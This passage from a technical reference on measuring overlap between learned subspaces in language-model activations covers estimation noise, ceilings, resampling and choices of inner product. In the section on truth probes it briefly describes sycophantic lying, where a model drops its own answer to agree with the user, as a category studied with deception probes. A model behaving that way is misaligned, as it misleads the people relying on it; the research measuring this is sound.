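Yu and colleagues give an example in which the estimated subspace can be perpendicular to the true one. The true variance is 3 in every direction kept and 1 in every other direction. An error only slightly larger than 1 can bring all the estimated variances to about 2, and a tiny remaining difference then determines which directions are selected.

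For the right singular subspace of a map with strengths s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, the corresponding bound is

overlap ≥ 1 − (2(2s₁ + ‖E‖)‖E‖ / (s_r² − s_{r+1}²))².

If the strongest direction has strength 10 and the strengths on either side of the cutoff are 1.1 and 1.0, the bound is above 0 only for errors smaller than about 0.005. A map cut at rank 200 will often have even closer strengths on either side of the cutoff, so the bound is useless for it. The overlap may still be high, because the bound covers the worst possible error, one that acts precisely on the directions next to the cutoff, and random error is rarely concentrated there.

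Wang and Townsend (2026), in *Beyond Singular Value Gaps in Randomized Subspace Approximation*, avoid using the gap for error that comes from randomness in the SVD algorithm. Fast SVD software often multiplies the matrix by a few random vectors and works with the result, so two runs on the same matrix can return different subspaces. Wang and Townsend replace the ratio of the two strengths at the cutoff with a ratio of averages over all the strengths kept and all those discarded. For 100 strengths that fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, with seven kept, the ratio at the cutoff is 0.77 and the ratio of averages is 0.075. Their result doesn't cover error from limited data, and a researcher can avoid the algorithm's error by computing an exact SVD.

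### One signal in random noise

A simple model gives a typical overlap instead of a worst case. Take a d × d matrix

θuvᵀ + X,

where u and v are unit vectors, θ is the strength of the signal, and the entries of X are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1/d. In these units the largest singular value of the noise alone is close to 2. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out how well the top right singular vector recovers v when d is large. The squared cosine between them is 1 − 1/θ² if θ is above 1, and 0 otherwise. Below the threshold the signal still exists, but the top singular vector is noise.

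At θ = 1.5 the estimate has a squared cosine of 0.56 with the true direction v. A second estimate with fresh noise is equally accurate, but its squared cosine with the first is only 0.56 × 0.56, or 0.31. Each estimate is the sum of a part along v and a part in a random direction. In a large space the two random parts are almost perpendicular, so only the parts along v contribute to their overlap.

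| Signal strength θ | Overlap with the truth | Overlap between two estimates | Largest singular value observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 2.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 5.20 |

The last column is θ + 1/θ, also from Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi. Noise inflates weak signals, so a signal of strength 1.5 appears with a strength of 2.17, barely above what noise alone produces. For an averaged Jacobian, a researcher can estimate the noise level by reversing the sign of the Jacobians for half the examples before averaging, which cancels the signal and leaves the noise about the same size. Directions in the original average that are no stronger than the strongest direction in the sign-flipped average could easily be noise.

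Using more examples quickly raises the highest overlap that estimation error allows. Averaging n independent Jacobians shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, which is equivalent to multiplying θ by √n. If eight examples give θ = 1.5, the overlap between two estimates is 0.31. With 32 examples, θ is 3 and the overlap rises to 0.79. With four, θ is 1.06 and the overlap is 0.01.

When there are several signals of different strengths, the same formula gives how accurately each signal's direction is recovered. With four signals of strengths 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.8, two estimates of the same condition overlap by 0.92 at rank one, 0.86 at rank two, 0.67 at rank three and 0.51 at rank four. Overlap can therefore start high and fall with rank even when two conditions are identical, although this pattern might suggest that they share only their strongest directions.

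Two estimates can also agree without being accurate if they share noise. *Overlaps between eigenvectors of spiked, correlated random matrices* (Pacco and Ros, 2023) studies pairs of symmetric matrices that can have part of their noise in common. The recovery formula is the same for symmetric matrices. If all the noise is shared, the two estimates are identical, but at θ = 1.5 each has an overlap of only 0.56 with the true direction.

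### What the model leaves out

The noise in an averaged Jacobian is unlikely to be equally large in every entry. Jacobians from different prompts probably differ mostly along a limited set of directions, and by more for some prompts than others. The general result of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi allows non-uniform noise, but it requires the signal directions to be random relative to the noise directions. It also assumes only a few signals in a large matrix, whereas a learned map may have hundreds whose strengths decline smoothly, with no clear boundary between signal and noise.

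Trained probes depart from the model in other ways. Their matrices are far from square, which lowers the detection threshold to θ = 0.23 for a 12-class probe with d = 4,096. With a single direction, such as a difference between two class means, there is no threshold, and the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is θ²/(1 + θ²). But the error in a probe's weights is usually largest where the activations vary least, because the data constrain the weights least there. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, shrinks some of these errors but adds a bias. If two probes share that bias, their overlap can't be used to detect it.

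The formula is still useful as a rough guide to how much estimation error can reduce overlap. It shows that two reasonable estimates of the same direction can have an overlap of only 0.3. The researcher has to measure the reduction for a particular map.

### Two samples from one population

Bun, Bouchaud and Potters (2016), in *On the overlaps between eigenvectors of correlated random matrices*, asked how similar the eigenvectors of two covariance matrices should be if both come from independent samples of the same population. Let u be an eigenvector from one sample, w an eigenvector from the other, and v₁, v₂, … the true eigenvectors. For large matrices,

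E⟨u,w⟩² = Σ_k E⟨u,v_k⟩² E⟨w,v_k⟩²,

where E denotes an average over samples. The two sample eigenvectors resemble each other only through the true eigenvectors that both of them resemble. In the one-signal model a single term dominates the sum, which gives the 0.56 × 0.56 above.

This sum is not useful in practice because nobody knows the true eigenvectors. The main result of Bun and colleagues is that the expected overlap can be computed from the sample eigenvalues alone. A researcher can therefore predict the overlap two samples would have if they came from the same population, and reject that assumption if the measured overlap differs from the prediction by more than random variation allows.

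Bun and colleagues applied this test to the daily returns of 300 US stocks. They split 2,400 trading days between 2004 and 2013 into an early and a late half, then drew 600 distinct days from each half and compared the eigenvectors, repeating the draw and comparison 100 times. The measured overlaps differed from the predicted ones for the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, even after they adjusted for correlated and extreme returns. The difference was largest for the eigenvector that represents the market as a whole. They attribute it to real changes in the main patterns of co-movement between stocks over the period.

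For a language model, the d activation coordinates take the place of the stocks, and prompts take the place of the days. Matching the stock data's ratio of variables to observations at d = 4,096 would require 8,192 prompts per condition. Tokens from one text resemble each other, so they count as fewer independent observations than there are tokens. In the stock data, the adjustment is equivalent to treating the 600 days as 545.

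The formula covers eigenvectors of covariance matrices, not the singular vectors of learned maps. For a learned map, a permutation of condition labels tests the same hypothesis:

1. Put the examples from both conditions into one pool.
2. Randomly divide the pool into two groups of the original sizes, keeping near-copies of an example together.
3. Fit a map to each group and compute the overlap.
4. Repeat, and count how often the overlap is at least as low as the real one.

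This test takes little compute with averaged Jacobians, because the researcher computes each prompt's Jacobian once and then recomputes only the averages for each division of the pool. With four prompts in each condition, there are 35 ways to divide the pool, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/35, or about 0.03. With thousands of prompts, the test will detect differences too small to matter. Almost any two conditions differ slightly, so the researcher also needs to know how large the difference is.

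### Measuring the same-condition ceiling

The same-condition ceiling is the overlap between two independent estimates of one condition's subspace. In an early example, *LoRA* trained two rank-64 updates of GPT-3 with different random seeds and compared their subspaces at every combination of ranks. The trained updates shared some directions, more in the attention query weights than in the value weights, while two random Gaussian matrices used as a reference shared none.

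LoRA's comparison of ranks 8 and 64 suggested that training reproduces few directions. The strongest direction overlapped by more than 0.5, but the others did not overlap significantly, and the paper suggests that they may be mostly noise accumulated during training. Performance depended little on them, since accuracy on WikiSQL, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. Low overlap between rank-64 updates for two different tasks would therefore be expected even if the tasks had the same useful direction.

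*Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* compares the spans of the factors B and A, which corrects for two runs that express the same update with different factors. A measured ceiling is still needed because two runs can also learn different updates, which this comparison doesn't correct for.

To measure a ceiling for conditions A and B:

1. Divide each condition's examples into two halves, again keeping near-copies together.
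2. Fit a separate map to each half with its own random seed, and keep the same rank r for all four.
3. Compute the overlap between the two halves of A, and call it R_A. Do the same for B to get R_B.
4. Compute the four overlaps between a half of A and a half of B, and call their average X.
5. Repeat with many random divisions, and average R_A, R_B and X over them.

The choice of what to change between the two estimates determines which errors the ceiling includes.

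| Second estimate uses | Error included | Error left out |
|---|---|---|
| the same examples and a new seed | randomness in training the map | choice of examples |
| other examples in the same prompt format | choice of examples | effects of the format |
| other examples in another format | choice of examples and format | anything common to both formats |

The cross-condition estimates should differ in the same ways as the two estimates of A. If both conditions use one prompt format but the two estimates of A use different formats, X can exceed the ceiling. The same can happen with low-rank updates that start from the same random matrix in both conditions, because training may leave much of that matrix unchanged.

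X also has to be computed from halves of the data, not all of it. In the model above, eight examples gave an overlap of 0.31 and four gave 0.01. If a researcher compared two identical conditions using all eight examples in each, but measured the ceiling on groups of four, the cross-condition overlap would be about 25 times the supposed maximum.

A coding error may cause a low ceiling. In *Mostly Reading* (2026), a study of low-rank updates that each learn one document, some stored results came from runs with a penalty on repeated words and others from runs without it. The researchers at first mistook the resulting spread for irreproducible output. Once all runs used the same settings, all 150 scores repeated exactly.

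### Placing the overlap between chance and ceiling

The cross-condition overlap depends on how well each condition's subspace was estimated. Let c = r/d be the isotropic chance level, and suppose that error shrinks every part of the true subspace by the same factor and scatters the rest evenly over the whole space. Then the average projection onto an estimate of A satisfies

E[P̂_A] − cI = k_A(P_A − cI),

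where k_A is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for pure noise. For independent estimates it follows that

E[X] − c = k_A k_B (overlap(A,B) − c)

E[R_A] − c = k_A² (1 − c),

and likewise for B. Dividing removes the unknown factors:

(X − c) / √((R_A − c)(R_B − c)) ≈ (overlap(A,B) − c) / (1 − c).

The right-hand side is the rescaled overlap from the previous section. Psychologists use the same reasoning, which they call correction for attenuation, to adjust correlations between unreliable tests.

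For example, let r = 160 and d = 4,096, so that chance is 0.039. If R_A is 0.42, R_B is 0.30 and X is 0.25, the rescaled overlap is 0.67. The data are then consistent with a true overlap of about 0.68, although an X of 0.25 would suggest mostly separate subspaces if the ceiling were ignored. A report should give X, R_A, R_B and the chance level as well as the rescaled overlap, so that readers can see how much of the 0.68 comes from the correction.

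The ceiling can also show that noise alone is an unlikely explanation for a low overlap. In the hallucination study by Lee, Seo and Lim, directions estimated from two halves of the general-question dataset have a cosine of 0.849, so that dataset's direction is quite reliable, but the direction for dialogues might be a poor estimate. For noise alone to explain the average cosine of 0.116 between datasets, directions from two halves of a dialogue dataset would need a cosine of about 0.016. That is close to the value for two random directions, and a direction estimated that poorly could hardly detect hallucinations.

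### When the correction is unsafe

The correction assumes that error affects every direction in the subspace equally, but strong directions are easier to estimate than weak ones. With r = 2 in a large space, for example, the data might determine each condition's first direction perfectly and its second not at all. If the two conditions share the first direction and their second directions are perpendicular, X and both ceilings are 0.5, so the corrected overlap is 1. If they share only the second direction, X is 0 and so is the corrected overlap. The true overlap is 0.5 in both cases. Correcting the overlap separately at several ranks would reveal part of this problem, because the ceiling drops sharply when r goes from one to two.

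When the ceiling is close to chance, the ratio is too unstable to interpret. For example, with a chance level of 0.04, a ceiling of 0.06 and a cross-condition overlap of 0.05, the ratio is 0.5, but a change of 0.01 in the cross-condition overlap would move it to 0 or 1. The researcher can safely conclude only that they need more data or a lower rank.

The derivation also fails if estimation error favours particular directions, as it usually does in real activations. Replacing c with a covariance-matched chance level is sensible, but the result then describes where X lies between two reference values and no longer estimates the true overlap. Ratios above 1 are worth reporting unchanged. They may come from random variation, or from prompts, examples or starting weights that the two conditions share.

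### Why resampling with replacement misleads

The bootstrap is a common way to measure uncertainty. It draws a new dataset of the same size from the original examples with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. For subspaces, the bootstrap can greatly overstate how reproducible an estimate is.

The problem is clearest for a method whose subspace is the span of its training activations, such as minimum-norm regression. If each dataset has eight perpendicular activations in 4,096 dimensions, the subspaces from two independent datasets would overlap by about 0.002. But a bootstrap dataset contains on average 5.25 of the original eight examples, and two bootstrap datasets share 3.45 of them on average. Their subspaces therefore overlap by about 0.66, even though new data would produce an almost entirely different subspace.

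Riabov, Tikhonov and Bouchaud (2025), in *Eigenvector overlaps of sample covariance matrices with intersecting time periods*, extended the formula of Bun and colleagues to samples that share some observations. When they repeated the test on 300 US stocks, the evidence of real change in the market was strong for samples that shared few days and weakened as they shared more. Resampling also makes estimation errors correlated. The errors in two bootstrap covariance matrices from a large dataset have a correlation of 0.5, the same as for two samples that share half their observations.

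Repeated examples can also make each estimate worse. The noise in an average over a large bootstrap dataset has about twice the variance of the noise in the original average. In the one-signal model, this lowers θ from 1.5 to 1.06 and the overlap with the truth from 0.56 to 0.11. The overlap between bootstrap estimates therefore has two errors of opposite sign, and no general rule determines which is larger.

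Drawing examples without replacement from separate halves avoids both problems. Bun and colleagues sampled their trading days this way, although they call the procedure a bootstrap. The spread over many random divisions is not a standard error, because the divisions reuse the same examples. With language models, it is often easy to write more prompts, and a second dataset gives a more reliable ceiling than any way of reusing the first.

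### Ten pairs from five conditions

Studies with several conditions usually compare every pair. Five conditions give ten pairs, and each condition appears in four of them. If the estimate for one condition is poor, all four of its overlaps will be too low, and a test that treats the ten values as independent will understate the uncertainty. When the variation between pairs comes entirely from differences between the conditions, the usual standard error of the average overlap is too small by a factor of about 2.4.

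Mostly Reading had a similar problem when it combined updates for different documents. Some of its confidence intervals were based on only five collections, which had documents in common. The paper warns that such intervals contain the true value less often than they should, and it relies instead on comparisons pooled over all 56 collections.

Permuting the condition labels accounts for the dependence. In an invented example, conditions A, B and C concern physical things, D and E concern abstract ones, and a researcher wants to know whether overlap is higher within the two groups than between them.

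| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| B | | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| C | | | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| D | | | | 0.24 |

The four pairs within a group average 0.27 and the six pairs between groups average 0.175, a difference of 0.095. Every within-group value is higher than every between-group value. If the ten values were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 210 (p = 0.005).

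A permutation test on the labels instead moves whole conditions. It labels two of the five conditions "abstract" and recomputes the difference, for each of the ten possible choices. The real labels give the largest difference, well above the next largest of 0.016, but the p-value is still 1/10. With five conditions in groups of three and two, this test cannot give a significant result at the 0.05 level. Seven conditions in groups of four and three have 35 arrangements, so the p-value can be as low as 0.03.

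If the abstract conditions also have lower ceilings, their estimates are noisier, and overlaps involving them will be lower for that reason alone. The researcher should correct each overlap for its own pair of ceilings before permuting, if the ceilings are far enough above chance.

Resampling the conditions with replacement would be worse than treating the pairs as independent. Two draws from five conditions have a 1 in 5 chance of being the same condition, and a subspace's overlap with itself is 1. In the example, this would raise the expected average overlap from 0.21 to 0.37. A simple alternative is to leave out one condition at a time and report how much the average changes.

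## Choosing the inner product

The overlaps so far all use the ordinary inner product. It gives a step of one unit the same length along every coordinate, and every angle and projection depends on that choice. Changing the scale of a single coordinate can make perpendicular directions nearly parallel, although the activations still carry the same information. (Calculations and examples in this section without a named source are original to this reference.)

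### What stretching does to angles

Suppose two concept vectors, each a difference between activations, are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Multiplying the first activation coordinate by ten and dividing every weight that multiplies it by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But the concept vectors become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98.

A probe's weights change in the opposite way. A probe with weights (1, 1) needs weights (0.1, 1) in the copy to give the same scores, and a probe with weights (1, −1) needs (0.1, −1). The cosine between the two probes therefore goes from 0 to −0.98. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general rule. If every activation x becomes Ax, a difference vector v becomes Av, but a probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. The paper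 adds that researchers need an inner product to compute the cosines they offer as evidence that a network represents a concept linearly, but not to state the claim itself.

Some parts of the network can be stretched more freely than others. Attention layers compare "query" vectors with "key" vectors only through inner products, so multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its transposed inverse leaves the output unchanged. Yao and colleagues conclude that an ordinary angle between two queries is not a property of the function the model computes. The activations passed from layer to layer can be stretched less freely, because many models divide them by their ordinary length at each layer, and an arbitrary stretch would change the result. This gives some reason to use the ordinary inner product there, but it doesn't guarantee that the angles reflect what a probe detects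 or what an edit does.

### The Mahalanobis cosine

The Mahalanobis cosine counts each direction in proportion to the variance of the data along it. For two probes with weights u and v, and activations with covariance matrix Σ, it is

cos_Σ(u,v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv).

Two probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0. If the data have variance 100 along the first axis, variance 1 along the second and no correlation between them, the probes' Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.98.

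This number is the correlation between the two probes' scores. One probe adds the second coordinate to the first and the other subtracts it, but the second coordinate is usually so small that the scores are almost the same. Stretching activation space doesn't change the correlation, because Σ changes along with the probes.

The better-known Mahalanobis distance between data points uses Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) explains that probe weights need Σ because they transform inversely to data points. Concept vectors made from differences between activations transform like data points, so they need Σ⁻¹. Using the wrong matrix can reverse the result. With Σ⁻¹, the cosine in the example is −0.98.

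### Predicting how well truth probes transfer

A truth probe separates true statements from false ones, or honest answers from lies. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic-regression truth probe on each of several datasets, using layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their datasets covered five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), two kinds of lying and three existing tests of deception. They tested each probe on the other datasets and asked how well the cosine between two probes predicted the AUROC of this transfer.

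The Mahalanobis cosine predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. (R² is the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight line accounts for.) The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs. It didn't distinguish between the move from definitional to empirical truth (AUROC 0.99) and the move from sycophantic lying to definitional truth (AUROC 0.60). In sycophantic lying, the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user.

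Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues explain the gap by the low effective dimension of the data, which they put at fewer than 100 in the main text and fewer than 200 in the appendix, out of 8,192. Effective dimension measures how many directions share the variance. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances along the principal components, one common formula is

(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²),

which gives d if all the variances are equal and 1.02 for variances of 100 and 1. Two probes can have very different weights along the thousands of directions in which the data hardly vary and still give similar scores.

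The effective dimension depends on the dataset as well as the model. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) reduced Llama-3-8B activations from 4,096 dimensions to 100 principal components, and probes still distinguished machine-written from human-written text almost as well. Activations for machine-written text also had a lower effective rank, a similar measure of how widely variance is spread, than those for human-written text.

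A low effective dimension also raises the chance level of Mahalanobis cosines, as it does for overlap. If the effective dimension is 100, Mahalanobis cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of about 0.1, compared with 0.011 for ordinary cosines in 8,192 dimensions.

### Why the relation is nearly a straight line

The follow-up by Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte covered three models, four layers of the largest one, and 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. They split each target dataset in half. They used one half to compute the covariance and train the reference probe, and the other to measure how well probes from other datasets worked. The table gives R² for each way of computing the cosine. The cosine in the last column uses the variance of each coordinate but ignores correlations between coordinates.

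| Task and model | Mahalanobis cosine | Ordinary cosine | Variances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.980 | 0.441 | 0.438 |
| Gender, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.976 | 0.723 | 0.675 |
| General language tasks, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Truth, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.935 | 0.530 | 0.438 |
| Truth, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.994 | 0.656 | 0.717 |

To explain the pattern, they assume two classes of equal size and probe scores that are Gaussian within each class. Let s be the distance between the classes' mean scores, divided by the standard deviation within a class. Then AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. If the reference probe separates the classes almost perfectly, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). Both quantities rise steeply near s = 0 and level off as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.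 For example, s = 1 gives a cosine of 0.45 and an AUROC of 0.76, and s = 2 gives 0.71 and 0.92. The line 0.5 + 0.58 × cosine gives AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.91 at these two points.

A reference probe that separates the classes almost perfectly gives scores that are nearly the labels themselves. The Mahalanobis cosine is then close to the correlation between the other probe's scores and the labels, so we should expect it to track AUROC. The calculation also needs labelled data from the target task, as Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte acknowledge, and anyone who has such data can measure transfer directly. I therefore think the R² of 0.98 is good evidence that the Mahalanobis cosine measures the right thing for decoding, but not that it can forecast transfer to tasks without labels.

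### Which covariance to use

Both studies use the total covariance of the target data, which includes the difference between the classes. Replacing it with the within-class covariance lowered R² from 0.98 to 0.83, because the cosine then becomes proportional to s and no longer levels off when AUROC does. Shrinkage, which stabilises a covariance estimate by pulling it towards a simpler matrix, made almost no difference.

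The fit also depends on the type of probe. R² was 0.79 when the reference was a difference between class means instead of a logistic-regression probe. The slope of the line also depends on class balance and on how separable the classes are, so pooling very different tasks can worsen the fit. In simulations by Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, R² fell to 0.84 when some tasks had very unequal class sizes, and to 0.67 when the tasks varied in how hard their classes were to separate.

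The covariance comes from the target task, so the cosine between the same two probes can change when the researcher swaps source and target. The alignment index has the same asymmetry. This asymmetry makes sense for transfer, which also runs from a source to a target. For a symmetric comparison of two conditions, the researcher needs a single covariance, such as the average of the two conditions' covariances or one estimated from a broad sample of text.

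### Concepts in low-variance directions

Weighting by variance gives little weight to a direction along which the data barely vary, even if later layers respond strongly to it. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) report in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* that concepts tend to lie in low-variance directions. In 17 models, they computed vectors for 27 concepts, such as male to female and country to capital, by averaging the activation differences between matched word pairs. They then added directions in order of decreasing variance until these captured half of a concept vector's squared length. On average, the directions they needed accounted for 92.6% of the total variance for concept vectors and 75.8% for random directions.

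The variance in this study is across the unembedding vectors, which convert the last layer's activation into a score for each token, so the result doesn't directly show that activations vary little along concept directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues provide some evidence about activations themselves, since true and false statements were mixed along the top principal components of their data.

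The pattern is also weaker than the averages suggest. In two models, Llama-3.2-1B and OLMoE-1B-7B, concept vectors reached half their squared length sooner than random directions. Subtracting matched words cancels what they share, which could itself remove high-variance components, so Acharya and colleagues repeated the analysis with linear probes. On an index where lower values mean more weight on low-variance directions, the probes in Qwen2.5-3B averaged −0.185, but random directions averaged −0.175.

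Acharya and colleagues tested the effect of these directions by splitting each concept vector into parts and adding each part to the activations at four layers. One part lay in the tenth of directions with the most variance and another in the tenth with the least. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the high-variance part raised perplexity by 383% and the low-variance part by 223%. In Gemma-2-2b, a gentler edit raised it by 4.8% with the high-variance part and 1.8% with the low-variance part. The high-variance part also raised perplexity more in Llama-3.2-3B, but not in Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-3B. In Qwen2.5-3B, the low-variance part raised it far more at high strength. The researchers chose which strengths to highlight after seeing all the results, and perplexity measures side effects, not whether the intended concept changed.

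They also trained probes to recognise parts of speech. In six of eight models, probes on the high-variance tenth were more accurate than probes on the low-variance tenth, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. In the other two, both from the Qwen 2.5 family, the low-variance tenth was better by 1.4 and 1.9 points. Qwen3-4B followed the majority on English text but not on Chinese text. Probes on the full activation were 78 to 86% accurate, compared with at most 64% for either tenth, so neither group of directions holds most of the information.

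Two directions can have a high Mahalanobis cosine but opposite causal effects. Suppose the later layers respond to the first coordinate plus 20 times the second. Adding the probe direction (1, 1) to an activation changes the response by 21, while adding (1, −1) changes it by −19. If the coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, the Mahalanobis cosine between these directions is still 0.98.

Results for real truth directions also differ between decoding and intervention. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found a direction that separates true from false across all their domains, and others that work in only one domain. They added these directions to the activations of Llama-8B while it answered factual questions, and measured how much this changed the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general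 direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, and the questions suit the directions for factual domains better than the general direction, which also covers sycophancy.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues choose an inner product from the meanings of concepts. Their model of the final step is

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)),

where λ(x) is the last layer's activation for the text x, and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of the next token y. Replacing γ by Aγ and λ by A⁻ᵀλ leaves every probability unchanged, so the model's predictions can't determine which inner product is right.

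They therefore add a requirement. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed, as with gender and language in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". An inner product is causal if the directions of any two causally separable concepts are perpendicular under it. For differences between unembedding vectors, Park and colleagues use

⟨γ, γ'⟩_C = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ',

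where the covariance Cov(γ) gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight. The approach depends on several assumptions:

- Each concept is binary, and the differences between its matched pairs all point in the same direction.
- Enough mutually separable concepts exist to span the space.
- For a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of separable concepts are independent.

The last assumption is doubtful, because a vocabulary contains many word fragments and rare tokens, and they count as much as common words.

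Activations need the inverse of the weighting used for tokens. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) turns the causal inner product into the ordinary one by applying a matrix A to the token vectors and A⁻ᵀ to the activations. If A is Cov(γ)^(−1/2), the inner product between two activation vectors λ and λ' becomes λᵀ Cov(γ) λ'. In the theory of Park and colleagues, the causal inner product also converts a concept's token direction γ̄ into the activation direction Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄, which links probing with intervention.

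That conversion divides each component by the variance along it, so it shifts a concept's weight towards low-variance directions. With variances of 100 and 1, for example, it turns (1, 1) into (0.01, 1). Acharya and colleagues found that differences between unembedding vectors favoured high-variance directions, while differences between activations favoured low-variance ones. The theory predicts a shift in that direction, although they present it as a discovery that came out of a failed test of the causal inner product.

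The failed test measured whether the causal inner product helps carry a concept direction from one language to another. Across 68 combinations of model and language pair, using it beat a plain rotation 50.3% of the time, while using a fake covariance with the same variances but random directions did so 51.0% of the time. However, the test may not have been fair. It multiplied concept vectors by the inverse square root of the covariance, which is right for token vectors, but Acharya and colleagues describe their concept vectors as differences between activations, which under the theory should be multiplied by the square root itself.

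Perpendicular directions are also weak evidence that the causal inner product is the correct one. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats causal inner products near zero as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of the method, argues that the orthogonality reported for categories and hierarchies appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. One reason is that the causal inner product whitens the token vectors, and unrelated directions in thousands of whitened dimensions are nearly perpendicular by chance. Convincing evidence would also include inseparable concepts whose directions are clearly not perpendicular.

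The formula applies only to the last layer. If a researcher compares maps at layer 15, no derivation connects Cov(γ) to the activations there.

### From two directions to two subspaces

Any of these inner products can be written as uᵀMv, with M the matrix of weights. To compute the overlap of two subspaces under M:

1. Multiply both bases by the square root of M, giving M^(1/2)V_A and M^(1/2)V_B.
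2. Make the columns of each result orthonormal again, for example with a QR decomposition, and call the new bases Q_A and Q_B.
3. Compute the principal angles and the overlap as before, with Q_A and Q_B in place of V_A and V_B.

For example, the planes span(e1, e2) and span(e1, ½e2 + (√3/2)e3) have an ordinary overlap of 0.625. Let M give weight 9 to e2 and weight 1 to the other axes. The shared line still has a cosine of 1, while the other cosine rises from 0.5 to 0.87, so the overlap is 0.875. If the weight of 9 is on e3 instead, the overlap is 0.52. Skipping the second step when the weight of 9 is on e2 gives 10.6, which is invalid because an overlap cannot exceed 1.

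With M = Σ, the overlap is the mean squared canonical correlation between the scores V_Aᵀx and V_Bᵀx. It extends the Mahalanobis cosine to subspaces, and for r = 1 it equals the square of that cosine. This choice suits probe weights and the input directions of averaged Jacobians, because both describe which parts of the input affect a map's output. Differences between activations need M = Σ⁻¹, which requires either enough data for Σ to be invertible or a small constant added to the diagonal of Σ.

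The inner product also affects which directions the researcher keeps. For M = Σ, it is better to compute the SVD of WΣ^(1/2), the covariance-weighted SVD described earlier, before choosing r. Its top r right singular vectors are already orthonormal in the new coordinates, so they can serve as Q_A directly.

A covariance estimated from few examples can inflate the overlap. With n activations, the estimate of Σ has rank at most n − 1, so all transformed subspaces lie in the same space of at most n − 1 dimensions. Two unrelated subspaces of rank 200 would have an average overlap of about 0.2 with 1,000 activations, even if the true variance were equal in all 4,096 dimensions. The chance level and the same-condition ceiling need recomputing with the new inner product and the same number of examples.

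### Matching the inner product to the question

| Question | Inner product | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Do two probes or maps respond alike on real data? | Σ from those data | hides differences in low-variance directions |
| Do two sets of activation differences agree, relative to normal variation? | Σ⁻¹ | magnifies noise where variance is small |
| Do two edits of equal length change the activation in similar directions? | ordinary | doesn't account for what later layers respond to |
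| Do two edits change the output in similar ways? | average of JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian from the edited activation to the output | holds only for small edits |
| Are two token-level concepts separable at the last layer? | causal | depends on assumptions about the vocabulary |

The ordinary inner product is also the natural choice for subspaces found by distributed alignment search, because the method's edits are ordinary perpendicular projections. For a learned linear map, I would report both the ordinary overlap and the one weighted by Σ. If the weighted overlap is much higher, the conditions share the high-variance directions and differ in the low-variance ones. Neither overlap measures whether the low-variance directions affect the output, so testing that requires an intervention.

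## Testing whether shared subspaces have shared effects

Overlap compares two subspaces with each other, not with the later layers that turn activations into output. Two conditions can vary along the same direction, and so have an overlap of 1, even if the later layers ignore that direction. Finding out whether a shared subspace has shared effects therefore requires an intervention. (Calculations and examples in this section without a named source are original to this reference.)

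Geometry can also suggest the wrong mechanism. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding six and eight as in an ordinary sum, then converting 14 to February in later layers. Its activations for the months lie roughly on a circle, which suggests that it instead moves six steps around the circle. But at the last token, where the model computes the answer, the circle appeared only in layers 22 to 25, after the answer had begun to emerge at layer 18.

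### Three replacement tests

Let h_o be the activation for the prompt that the researcher edits, h_c the activation for a second prompt with a different answer, and P_A and P_B the projections onto the subspaces of conditions A and B. Three edits test B's subspace:

- **Replace the subspace component:** h_o + P_B(h_c − h_o). If this changes the output as much as replacing the whole activation, the subspace is sufficient at that layer.
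- **Replace the complement:** h_o + (I − P_B)(h_c − h_o). If the output stays the same, the rest of the activation isn't sufficient by itself.
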